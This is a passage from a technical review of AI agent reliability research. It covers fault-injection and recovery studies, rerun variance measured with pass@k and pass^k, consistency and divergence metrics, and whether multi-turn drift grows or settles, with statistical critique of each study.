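Other researchers keep the request the same and change a single step in the middle of a run. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-14B at temperature zero on 75 text-based household tasks and replaced one observation a quarter of the way through. A plausible but outdated observation reduced success more than a message saying that the observation was unavailable. The agent succeeded 81% of the time with the correct observation, 72% with the message, and 60% with the observation from two actions earlier.

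They also copied runs at a chosen point and continued them both with and without an extra "look" action, which shows the current surroundings again. When the agent had received an outdated observation, looking again turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, over 106 tasks. When its observations had all been correct, looking again turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures. A harmless extra step therefore changed the outcome of about one run in 13. This is strong evidence that small differences can spread, although some of these eight changes might come from rounding.

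In a further test on outdated observations, the extra action turned ten failed tasks into successes, and eight of those also succeeded when the researchers hid the action's result. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on seeing the new information. But interrupting the agent wasn't enough to produce it, since asking the agent to reconsider its plan without the extra action raised success by only 1.5 points, compared with 10.5 points for the action with its result hidden.

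Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, compared visible and silent faults. At fixed points in a task, a tool returned either an error message or a well-formed but wrong result. The fault affected either one call or every call to that tool. The table gives success rates in percent with an ordinary prompt and one that warns about failures.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary → warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary → warned |
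|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 → 76.3 | 71.3 → 68.8 |
| Error message, one call | 49.0 → 75.5 | 59.8 → 65.3 |
| Error message, every call | 27.0 → 39.5 | 30.0 → 42.5 |
| Wrong result, one call | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.8 → 43.3 |
| Wrong result, every call | 6.0 → 25.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |

Without a warning, the agents hardly ever recovered from a wrong result that occurred only once, even though repeating the call would have fixed it. The warning helped a great deal, so part of the problem was that the agents were not checking results.

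Older models show the same weakness. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument of the first tool call after the agent had written it, so that a request for London's weather might return Manchester's. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 157 of the 286 cases where the answer changed from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. When a panel of three language models graded the same answers, the error rate rose by only 2.5 points. The panel's reference texts described the tasks without giving the correct values, and the panel marked about two thirds of the answers wrong even without the altered argument, which left little room for the effect to show.

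### Why recovery rates differ so much

Models recover far more often when the altered step is part of their own reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine open-weight models on problems that all of them had solved. They inserted random characters, false facts or faulty steps, then let the model continue eight times. In most cases the majority of continuations still reached the right answer, though recovery could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning so far, which should be harmless, made the reasoning shorter and lowered accuracy. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to help a model find its errors.

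By contrast, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* that recovery was rare. They turned 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, altered the information in one turn, and ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, three times per condition. Of the effects that lasted beyond the turn in which they first appeared, 17.1% later disappeared and the rest persisted to the end. Many effects also appeared late. When the change was a misattributed citation, 74% of failures emerged at least two turns later.

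Much of this contrast probably comes from differences in what the agent can still check. In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, the complete problem was still in the context, so the model could work it out again. An agent that receives a wrong stock level from a tool has nothing to compare it with unless it makes another call. The 17.1% figure also excludes effects that disappeared within a single turn, so it understates overall recovery.

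The two studies also differ on timing. Early edits did more damage in the reasoning experiment, but Lyu and colleagues found that several changes did more damage late in a task. Replacing scientific terms with equivalents, the change closest to ordinary rewording, lowered accuracy by 3.4 points when made early and 9.6 points when made late. A chain of reasoning may already contain most of its answer near the end, while a late change to a multi-turn task leaves few turns in which to correct it.

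Errors that agents make by themselves fall between these extremes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors and found that agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median recovery took two or three steps, but the longest took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

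Whether an agent openly corrects an error also depends on where the error seems to come from. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that agents rarely reject a wrong claim when it appears as their own thought, but often reject the same text when it is labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The label mostly affects whether the agent mentions the error, and has less effect on the final answer, since agents often work out the right result without comment.

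An error may become impossible to undo well before anyone can see it. *PIVOT* (2026), which presents a method for repairing agent runs, describes 27 failures in which the wrong value first appeared when the agent assembled its final answer. To find out when each run became unrecoverable, the researchers kept its steps up to a certain point and let a fixed model continue from there. Of the 20 cases they could label, 14 became unrecoverable in the middle of the run and only two at the last step. Such estimates are imprecise, because one based on a single continuation fell within one step of the majority result only 63% of the time.

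## How far repeated runs of one agent spread apart

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with an identical prompt. The spread between such runs is the rerun baseline that any perturbation effect must exceed. It is also a practical problem, because if a shop's agent refuses a refund, the customer may get one by asking again. Some of the spread can remain even at temperature zero because of rounding and caching.

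### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Let p be the chance that an agent solves a task in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = p^k

For a task that the agent solves 80% of the time, the two measures soon move apart.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
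|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 8 | 99.9997% | 17% |

The first measure suits work that someone can check, such as code with tests. The second suits an agent that handles the same kind of request repeatedly with nobody reviewing the results.

Average accuracy doesn't determine either measure for a whole benchmark. Suppose agent A solves each task 80% of the time, while agent B always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two. Both average 80% accuracy. Over four attempts, A has a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 41%, but B scores 80% on both because retrying never changes its results.

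Raising an observed success rate to the power k also overestimates pass^k. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight runs, this method gives a pass^4 of 0.75⁴ = 32%. The unbiased estimate is 21%, because only 15 of the 70 ways to choose four of those eight runs include no failures.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind built a test around this gap, using questions that most people find easy. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced it on 24 November. The technical report, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), describes 544 prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising.

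The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They produced at least one right answer in every family, but were right throughout in only 85.8% of families on average. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. The lowest-scoring model was right throughout in 18.6% of families.

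If each family score is based on four answers, these gaps are about what independent errors would produce. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time would get all four right about 89% of the time. For the weakest model, an accuracy of 66% on every question would give a pass^4 of about 19% and a pass@4 of about 99%, close to the reported values. Its errors would then be spread over many families rather than concentrated in a few that it can't do. If so, the gap mostly follows from single-attempt accuracy and doesn't point to a separate defect.

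The failure rates are also higher than for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The family score combines repetition with small changes to the question, so it doesn't measure the effect of repetition alone. Every prompt takes a single turn, so the test doesn't cover agents that build on their own earlier steps.

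### Consistency across two years of models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested full agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The agents used 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. It attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed this. In the formulas below, p̂ is the share of an agent's five runs on a task that succeeded.

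| Measure | Formula | What earns the top score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks | Every task always solved or always failed |
| Action frequencies | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between runs | The same actions in the same proportions |
| Action order | 1 − average of (edits needed ÷ length of longer run) | The same actions in the same order |
| Resource use | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean) | The same cost, time and number of calls |
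| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | No loss of average accuracy |

Robustness was calculated for three kinds of change: tool faults with a 20% probability, different data formats and tool names, and five paraphrases of each instruction.

Outcome consistency is closely related to the rerun baseline. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, two runs disagree 32% of the time, and the score is one minus twice the disagreement rate, or 0.36. Five runs are too few to estimate the score without bias. A task that the agent solves half the time should score 0 but averages 0.2 over five runs, because small samples are often more lopsided than the true rate.

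Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results, rose only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* leaderboard also shows a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

Part of the slow rise comes from how the score is built. Most models already scored close to 1 for handling tool faults and format changes, so two of the three robustness measures had little room to improve. Outcome consistency stayed low, which is more direct evidence that capable agents remain unpredictable. Faulty answer keys don't seem to explain the low consistency. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and removing them improved accuracy and calibration but didn't reliably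 improve consistency.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. But an agent that never succeeds also scores 1 on their outcome measure, and if it improves until it solves every task half the time, its score falls towards 0. This measure therefore depends on accuracy, although the paper describes its measures as independent of it, and some small models may look steady because they fail the same tasks every time.

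The models differed more in how well they handled paraphrased prompts than in how well they handled tool faults. With paraphrased prompts, most of the recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think this is because an airline request allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, while a reworded research question can lead to an entirely different web search. The robustness measure may understate the effect because it compares only average accuracy.

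### Which actions, and in what order

Agents scored much higher for repeating the same mix of actions than for repeating their sequence, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". Suppose one run of the shop's agent looks up the order, opens the returns policy, counts the days and answers, while another opens the policy before looking up the order. Both runs use each action equally often, so the score for the mix is 1. Turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for the sequence is 0.5.

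The formulas guaranteed the direction of this result, because the frequency score can never be lower than the order score. Reordering actions lowers the order score without changing the frequencies, while any change in the frequencies also requires edits to the sequence. The order score is also stricter about the same change. If one run makes six searches and reads four pages, and another makes five searches and reads five pages, the frequency score is 0.993 while the order score is at most 0.9. Only the size of the gap is informative, and the formulas account for part of it. A different order may also be harmless, as in the shop example, though it makes an agent harder to audit.

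In a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, call the two kinds of change composition drift and ordering drift. They propose a test that subtracts the rerun baseline. Let S be the average similarity between runs, from 0 to 1. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD² = S(original, original) + S(changed, changed) − 2 · S(original, changed)

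If runs on the same prompt have a similarity of 0.7 and runs on different prompts have a similarity of 0.6, the result is 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.2. If runs on different prompts also have a similarity of 0.7, the result is zero, however much the runs vary.

The similarity must be a kernel, meaning that it behaves like an inner product between vectors. For composition, Raj and colleagues use exp(−γ · JSD), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between action frequencies and γ sets how quickly similarity falls. For ordering, they use a global alignment kernel, because replacing JSD with edit distance might not give a valid kernel. The global alignment kernel sums exp(−λ · cost) over every possible alignment of two action sequences. As λ grows, the lowest-cost alignment dominates the sum and the measure approaches ordinary edit distance.

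The experiments covered two agents, Codex with GPT-5-mini and OpenHands with Kimi K2, with three runs per prompt. The main scores measure similarity under changed conditions without subtracting the ordinary spread between runs.

| Tasks and change | Agent | Composition | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, with the task description moved to an issue tracker | Codex | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| | OpenHands | 0.93 | 0.55 |
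| Data transformation, with altered column headings or dates | Codex | 0.96–0.98 | 0.64–0.65 |
| | OpenHands | 0.83–0.86 | 0.43 |
| Function calls, with XML instead of JSON | OpenHands | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The first change makes some ordering drift unavoidable because the agent has to query the tracker before it knows what to repair. In the last row, Kimi K2 wrote XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, and its accuracy fell to 0.1%, although the same function calls worked in JSON.

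The action record contains only tool names. In one pair of runs, the agent called the same tool with the same list of personality traits but set an optional parameter in only one run, and the two calls look identical in the record. If a shop's agent looked up the right customer in one run and the wrong customer in another, those calls would also look identical.

Raj and colleagues also examined where in the runs the differences occurred by giving later edits more weight. With shuffled column headings, Codex's edits came on average 22% of the way through the run, and the extra weight raised its order score from 0.65 to 0.71. OpenHands's edits came 48% of the way through, and its score fell from 0.43 to 0.38. The researchers regard early differences as mostly harmless exploration. That is plausible when the agent later collects the same information, but the fault-injection experiments described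 earlier showed that one wrong result near the start can persist to the end.

Their separate test checks whether pass/fail outcomes agree perfectly. Its null hypothesis is a consistency of exactly 1, which a single disagreement is enough to disprove, so the result gives little information about how large the problem is.

### A score for future disagreement

All of these measures require several finished runs. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict from the conversation so far how much two runs would disagree if both continued from that point.

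They begin with a distance between two actions a and a′, based on entailment, which holds when one statement implies another:

- d(a, a′) = 0 if each action entails the other
- d(a, a′) = 1 if either contradicts the other
- d(a, a′) = 0.5 otherwise

GPT-4.1 makes the judgement. Calls to the same tool with equivalent arguments should score 0, and calls with conflicting arguments should score 1. In a check on tool calls, GPT-4.1 labelled 97.6% of identical calls as equivalent and every pair of calls to different tools as contradictory.

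The next step adds up future disagreement. If two runs are in states s and s′, where a state is the whole conversation up to that point, their divergence is

U(s, s′) = E[d(a, a′)] + γ · E[U(next s, next s′)]

E stands for the average over the actions that the agent might take, and γ is a discount factor of 0.8. Replacing the U on the right by its own definition, again and again, gives

U = E[d₀ + 0.8 d₁ + 0.64 d₂ + 0.512 d₃ + …]

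where d₀ is the disagreement at the next action, d₁ the one after that, and so on. Two runs that contradict each other at every step reach the maximum, 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

The method compares runs step by step without realigning them, so it scores a harmless change in order as serious disagreement. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and the other books the flight first, the first two steps count as contradictions and add up to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, although both runs make the same bookings.

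Nobody can average over all possible conversations, so Abichandani and colleagues estimate U from recorded runs. A fixed text-embedding model turns each conversation into a vector, and a small network φ maps that to 256 numbers. The estimated divergence is

Û(s, s′) = α(‖φ(s)‖² + ‖φ(s′)‖²) + β · angle(φ(s), φ(s′))

with fixed positive constants α and β. For training, they take two runs of the same task and compare three steps, then use the network's own estimate for everything after that:

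target = d₀ + 0.8 d₁ + 0.64 d₂ + 0.512 · Û(states three steps later)

The network learns by reducing the squared difference between Û and this target.

The final step sets both states equal. The angle between a vector and itself is zero, which leaves the self-distance:

Û(s, s) = 2α‖φ(s)‖²

This is the Recursive Semantic Divergence of state s. A longer vector means that the network predicts more disagreement between two runs from this conversation. Once trained, the network needs only one calculation per turn and no repeated runs, so an operator could compute the divergence during a task.

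### Reading the bound

The true self-distance U is the average of D, the total discounted disagreement between two runs. Since D is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(D ≥ δ) ≤ U / δ

With a score U of 0.2, the chance that discounted disagreement reaches 1 is at most 20%. A second result is that, for scores below 0.25, at least a share 1 − 2U of the agent's possible next actions are equivalent to one another, which is at least 60% for a score of 0.2.

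The first guarantee mainly concerns the near future. A contradiction at the next action brings D to 1, but one that comes ten actions later adds only 0.11. Two runs could agree on their first eight actions and contradict each other at every action after that, and D would still stay below 1, because the remaining weights add up to 0.84. In the airline tasks, a contradiction this late might be about the refund.

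Both guarantees also apply to the true U, but the network only estimates it. Abichandani and colleagues show that errors in judging single steps can grow fivefold in the total. An error of 0.04 per step could therefore shift the score by 0.2, which is the whole score in this example. Their calculation doesn't include any error in fitting the network.

### Using the score in training

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen models, rewarding low predicted divergence. They tested the models on ToolSandbox, which includes calendar and web-search tasks, and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with eight runs at temperature zero on each of eight test tasks. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of a score for how quickly the agent makes progress. It also gives the average share of the task completed by the end.

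| Benchmark | Model | Variation, before → after | Final progress, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.90 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.36 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 → 0.28 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.41 → 0.45 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.32 → 0.91 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.31 → 0.35 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.44 → 0.36 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
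| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.48 → 0.43 | 0.69 → 0.72 |

Variation, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean score, fell in seven of the eight cases, but some of these results look better than they are because a higher mean also lowers this measure. For Qwen2.5-3B on τ²-bench, multiplying the variation by the mean score suggests that the standard deviation barely changed, from about 0.26 to 0.25, so the agent mostly made more progress rather than becoming steadier. The same calculation for ToolSandbox gives a real reduction, from 0.24 to 0.15.

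The one increase, for Qwen2.5-7B on τ²-bench, came partly from a task where the agent began to fail more consistently. Its average progress on that task fell from 0.375 to 0.125, while the standard deviation fell by less. The reward does not distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. Abichandani and colleagues think training avoided collapsing into constant failure because it started from a reasonably competent agent.

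They also directly measured the disagreement between finished runs, which the method was meant to reduce, for the 7B model. On ToolSandbox, the method reduced it from 0.67 to 0.32, while ordinary fine-tuning on successful examples left it almost unchanged at 0.66. In the longer airline conversations of τ²-bench, disagreement stayed at about 0.87 with the method, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.80. Each benchmark had only eight test tasks, so none of these comparisons is precise.

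### How the score differs from a Lyapunov exponent

Recursive Semantic Divergence resembles a Lyapunov exponent in that both follow two trajectories and reduce their separation to one number. But an exponent measures how fast the separation grows, while this score adds up how large it is. If one agent's runs disagree by an average of 0.2 at every step, the exponent is zero because the disagreement never grows, but the score is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1. If another agent's disagreement starts at 0.001 and doubles at every step until it reaches 1, the exponent is 0.69 per step until then, but the score is only 0.72.

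The second agent's score is low because of the discount, which puts 67% of the total weight on the first five steps. An exponent weights every step equally. Discounting keeps the sum finite and makes it possible to learn, but it hides slow growth that becomes serious only after many turns.

Recursive Semantic Divergence also differs from a Lyapunov exponent in that it starts both runs from the same state rather than from slightly different ones, so any difference has to come from sampling or numerical noise. A deterministic chaotic system would score zero, because two runs from the same state would never separate. An agent that picks at random between two tools at every step would score high even if rewording the prompt had no effect on it.

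The formula does allow a comparison between two different starting points, such as an original prompt s and a reworded one s′. Subtracting the average of their self-distances removes the rerun baseline, much as the MMD formula does:

Û(s, s′) − ½[Û(s, s) + Û(s′, s′)] = β · angle(φ(s), φ(s′))

The lengths of the vectors would then represent the ordinary spread, and the angle between them would represent the effect of rewording. Abichandani and colleagues trained the network only on pairs of runs from the same task and didn't test it on reworded prompts, so it is not yet known whether the angle measures that effect.

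## Whether drift over conversation turns keeps growing or settles

A small difference has many turns to grow in a long conversation. On one view, drift (a gradual move of behaviour away from the original goal or instructions) grows without limit because every reply builds on earlier mistakes. On another, drift settles at some level because a restoring force, such as the original request still in the context, pulls the behaviour back.

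Drift that keeps growing and drift that settles look much alike early in a conversation. If every turn adds one unit of drift and nothing removes it, drift reaches 3 after three turns and 20 after twenty. If each turn also removes a fifth of the existing drift, drift reaches 2.4 after three turns but never exceeds 5.

A conversation can settle on a wrong answer. Two conversations can also each stay at a steady distance from some reference while moving apart from each other.

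### When a request arrives in pieces

The best-known evidence for growing errors comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code or database queries, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60, which is five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours, and that answer then stays in the context.

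The study covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs per instruction. Scores were on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces over several messages. They fell only about 5% when all the pieces were in a single message, so splitting the information lost little of it. Spreading the pieces over several messages also more than doubled the gap between a model's good and bad runs (its 90th and 10th percentile scores), though the good runs' scores fell by only 16%.

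Some of that widening follows from the lower accuracy, because runs vary most on pass-or-fail tasks that a model solves about half the time. But conversations also seem to magnify small differences, since a gap of around 30 points remained with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero. When the models got the whole instruction at once, the gap was 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini.

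However, the damage doesn't keep growing with the number of turns. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested the same two models. Both did much worse with two pieces than with the whole instruction, but further splitting made little difference. If each turn multiplied the damage, eight pieces should have been far worse than two.

They also tried repeating the information, on four of the six tasks.

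| How the user gives the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each turn repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

After the recap, the model has the whole instruction, yet it still scores 14 to 18 points lower than when it gets everything in a single message. The remaining loss must come from the earlier turns of the conversation. The true loss may be larger, because Laban and colleagues score a model on its best answer from any turn, and a split instruction allows several attempts.

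Later work points to the model's own replies as one cause. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the mathematics task and found that deleting the model's earlier replies from the context recovered part of the loss. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to the model misjudging what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. Training results support their claim about ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to imitate their own answers to the complete instruction, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2026) reports an improvement from 62.6% to 75.1% after also rewarding models for holding back when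 they lack information.

Not all models lose much performance in multi-turn conversations. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses in all five models it tested, but the size of the loss depended on the combination of model and task, and the models that did best with complete instructions were not always the most robust.

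### Losses over longer runs

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested what happens when the work itself continues, which splitting one request into eight pieces can't show. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for edits that a second instruction reverses, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. A perfect editor would return the original document, so they chained ten of these round trips and scored how much of the original survived. The last column of the table shows the calculated amount that would remain if every round trip removed the same proportion as the first.

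| Model | After 2 edits | After 6 | After 10 | After 16 | After 20 | Constant-loss prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 75.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 85.4 | 79.4 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 83.0 | 73.3 | 66.4 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 53.3 | 48.3 | 41 |

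Errors accumulated in every model, but more and more slowly. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the last. Every edit was a separate session in which the model saw only the current document. It had no original from which to restore missing content, so the slowdown is not evidence of a restoring force.

Averaging over documents that degrade at different rates could produce the same slowdown in loss. If half the documents survived every edit intact and the other half lost 11.4% per round trip, the average loss would start at 5.7%, as for GPT-5.4, but 65% would remain at the end, compared with 56% if every document lost 5.7% each time. The documents did differ greatly: 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but most did badly in most other fields. The tests also reused edits once they ran out of new ones, and repeating an edit may do little further damage.

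The early scores predicted the later ones poorly. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty.

Programming conversations show a similar build-up. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through 542 tasks in which the user changed the requirements over eight turns. Between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked before, and later turns rarely restored it. A constant risk of 7% to 17% at each of the seven changes would give the same totals, so lost behaviour could accumulate this way even if the risk did not rise from turn to turn.

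In medical dialogues, whether scores kept falling depended on the model. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 between the first and third turns. GPT-4o's score fell at the second turn and then levelled off, while a Llama model's fell at every turn. But only 40 of the 238 conversations reached the sixth turn, and patients' follow-up questions may be harder, so the scores reflect changes in the questions as well as drift.

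### A model of drift with an equilibrium

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, make the most explicit case that drift settles. At each turn t, they compare the tested model's next-token probabilities q with those of a reference model, p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) · ln( qₜ(y) / pₜ(y) ), summed over all tokens y

It is zero when the two models agree exactly and has no upper limit. The reference was GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the same conversation history as the tested model. They then describe how the divergence changes from turn to turn:

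Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − rₜ

Here g is the systematic tendency to drift or return, η is random variation no larger than ε, and r is the effect of any reminder of the goal. An equilibrium D* is a level at which the expected change is zero.

The study measured drift in two settings. In an eight-turn writing task, the model had to keep producing three formal bullet points of limited length while the user made requests such as a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. Reminders came at turns 3 and 6. In the second setting, the models played customers in τ-bench's shopping and airline conversations, with reminders at turns 4 and 7. The divergence fluctuated in both settings but showed no runaway growth.

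To estimate the equilibrium, they fitted a straight line to the changes:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ + noise, which gives D* = −a/b

For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, the line's intercept a is 29.202 and its slope b is −1.432, so the equilibrium is 29.202 / 1.432 ≈ 20.4. The line predicts that a divergence of 25 will fall by 6.6 at the next turn and that a divergence of 15 will rise by 7.7. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a restoring force. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the changes that the line accounts for.

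| Model | Reminders | a | b | Equilibrium −a/b | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1.735 | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.742 | −1.250 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 15.507 | −1.049 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 15.818 | −1.007 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 29.202 | −1.432 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 42.927 | −2.444 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

Reminders lowered the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6. The paper describes a consistent downward shift, but the estimate for the 70B model rose. The τ-bench results are better evidence that reminders help. The average divergence of three models fell by 6% to 12%. Another language model rated how well they kept to their role and goal, and those ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

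### Why a negative slope proves little

Rolling a die repeatedly also produces a restoring force by this test. The next roll averages 3.5 whatever the last one was, so the expected change is −2.5 after a 6 and +2.5 after a 1. The fitted line has a = 3.5 and b = −1, which gives an "equilibrium" of 3.5, although no roll influences the next. Any series of independent random values gives a slope of −1, an R² of 0.5 and an equilibrium, −a/b, equal to the series average.

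Three of the six slopes in the table are within 0.05 of −1. For GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, R² is also 0.49, so both results look like independent noise around a constant level. This is still evidence against rapid growth, but not evidence that a large divergence causes a correction.

The fits also seem to rest on only seven points each, the number of steps in an eight-turn conversation. All the rank correlations the paper reports are values that seven points can produce. With so few points, slow growth could easily go unnoticed. A rise of 0.2 per turn would add 1.4 over the whole conversation, while the typical scatter around the line for the 70B model was 4.3.

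A slope can also be too steep for the drift to settle. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b = −2.444, so the fitted rule multiplies any deviation from the equilibrium (−a/b = 17.6) by −1.444 at each turn. A divergence that starts 1 above the equilibrium would be 1.4 below it at the next turn, then 2.1 above and 3.0 below. If the rule held, the drift would keep swinging more widely and would not settle at 17.6. More likely, the reminders changed the system partway through and one line doesn't fit both conditions.

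The paper's theoretical bound has a separate problem. For some λ between 0 and 1, and an average reminder strength r̄, it is

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ · |D₀ − D*| + (ε − r̄) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, r̄ = 2 and a starting distance of 4, the right-hand side is 2 at the start, which is already below the actual distance. By the second turn it is −1, but a distance cannot be negative. The error comes from holding D* fixed while reminders push the divergence down. If reminders of this strength acted at every turn, the equilibrium would move down by r̄ / (1 − λ) = 4, and the divergence would stay within ε / (1 − λ) = 2 of the new level despite noise. This correction agrees with the paper's informal claim that reminders shift the equilibrium.

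It is also unclear how much of the divergence is drift. Llama and GPT-4.1 would assign different probabilities even to the first reply, before any drift could occur. And because the reference model reads the tested model's earlier replies, drift in those replies may shift both models' predictions in the same direction and leave the divergence unchanged.

### Staying within bounds and staying close

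Even a sound demonstration that divergence stays bounded would not show that small differences die out. Chaotic systems are bounded too. A standard example is the rule

x → 4x(1 − x)

which keeps every starting value between 0 and 1 within that range forever. Two nearby values separate by a factor of two per step on average, a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so a difference of 0.001 takes only about ten steps to saturate.

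The method of Dongre and colleagues, applied to a long run of this rule, would give a slope of −1 and an equilibrium of 0.5. A reader could not tell from either number that the rule is chaotic. Its actual resting points are 0 and 0.75, and even a tiny disturbance at either one makes it move away.

Measuring prompt sensitivity requires the distance between two conversations with slightly different openings. A direct test would be to start many such pairs, continue both conversations in each pair with the same user messages, and compare the distance between them with the rerun baseline. Dongre and colleagues instead compared each conversation with a reference, so their experiments don't show whether the distance within such pairs keeps growing or settles.

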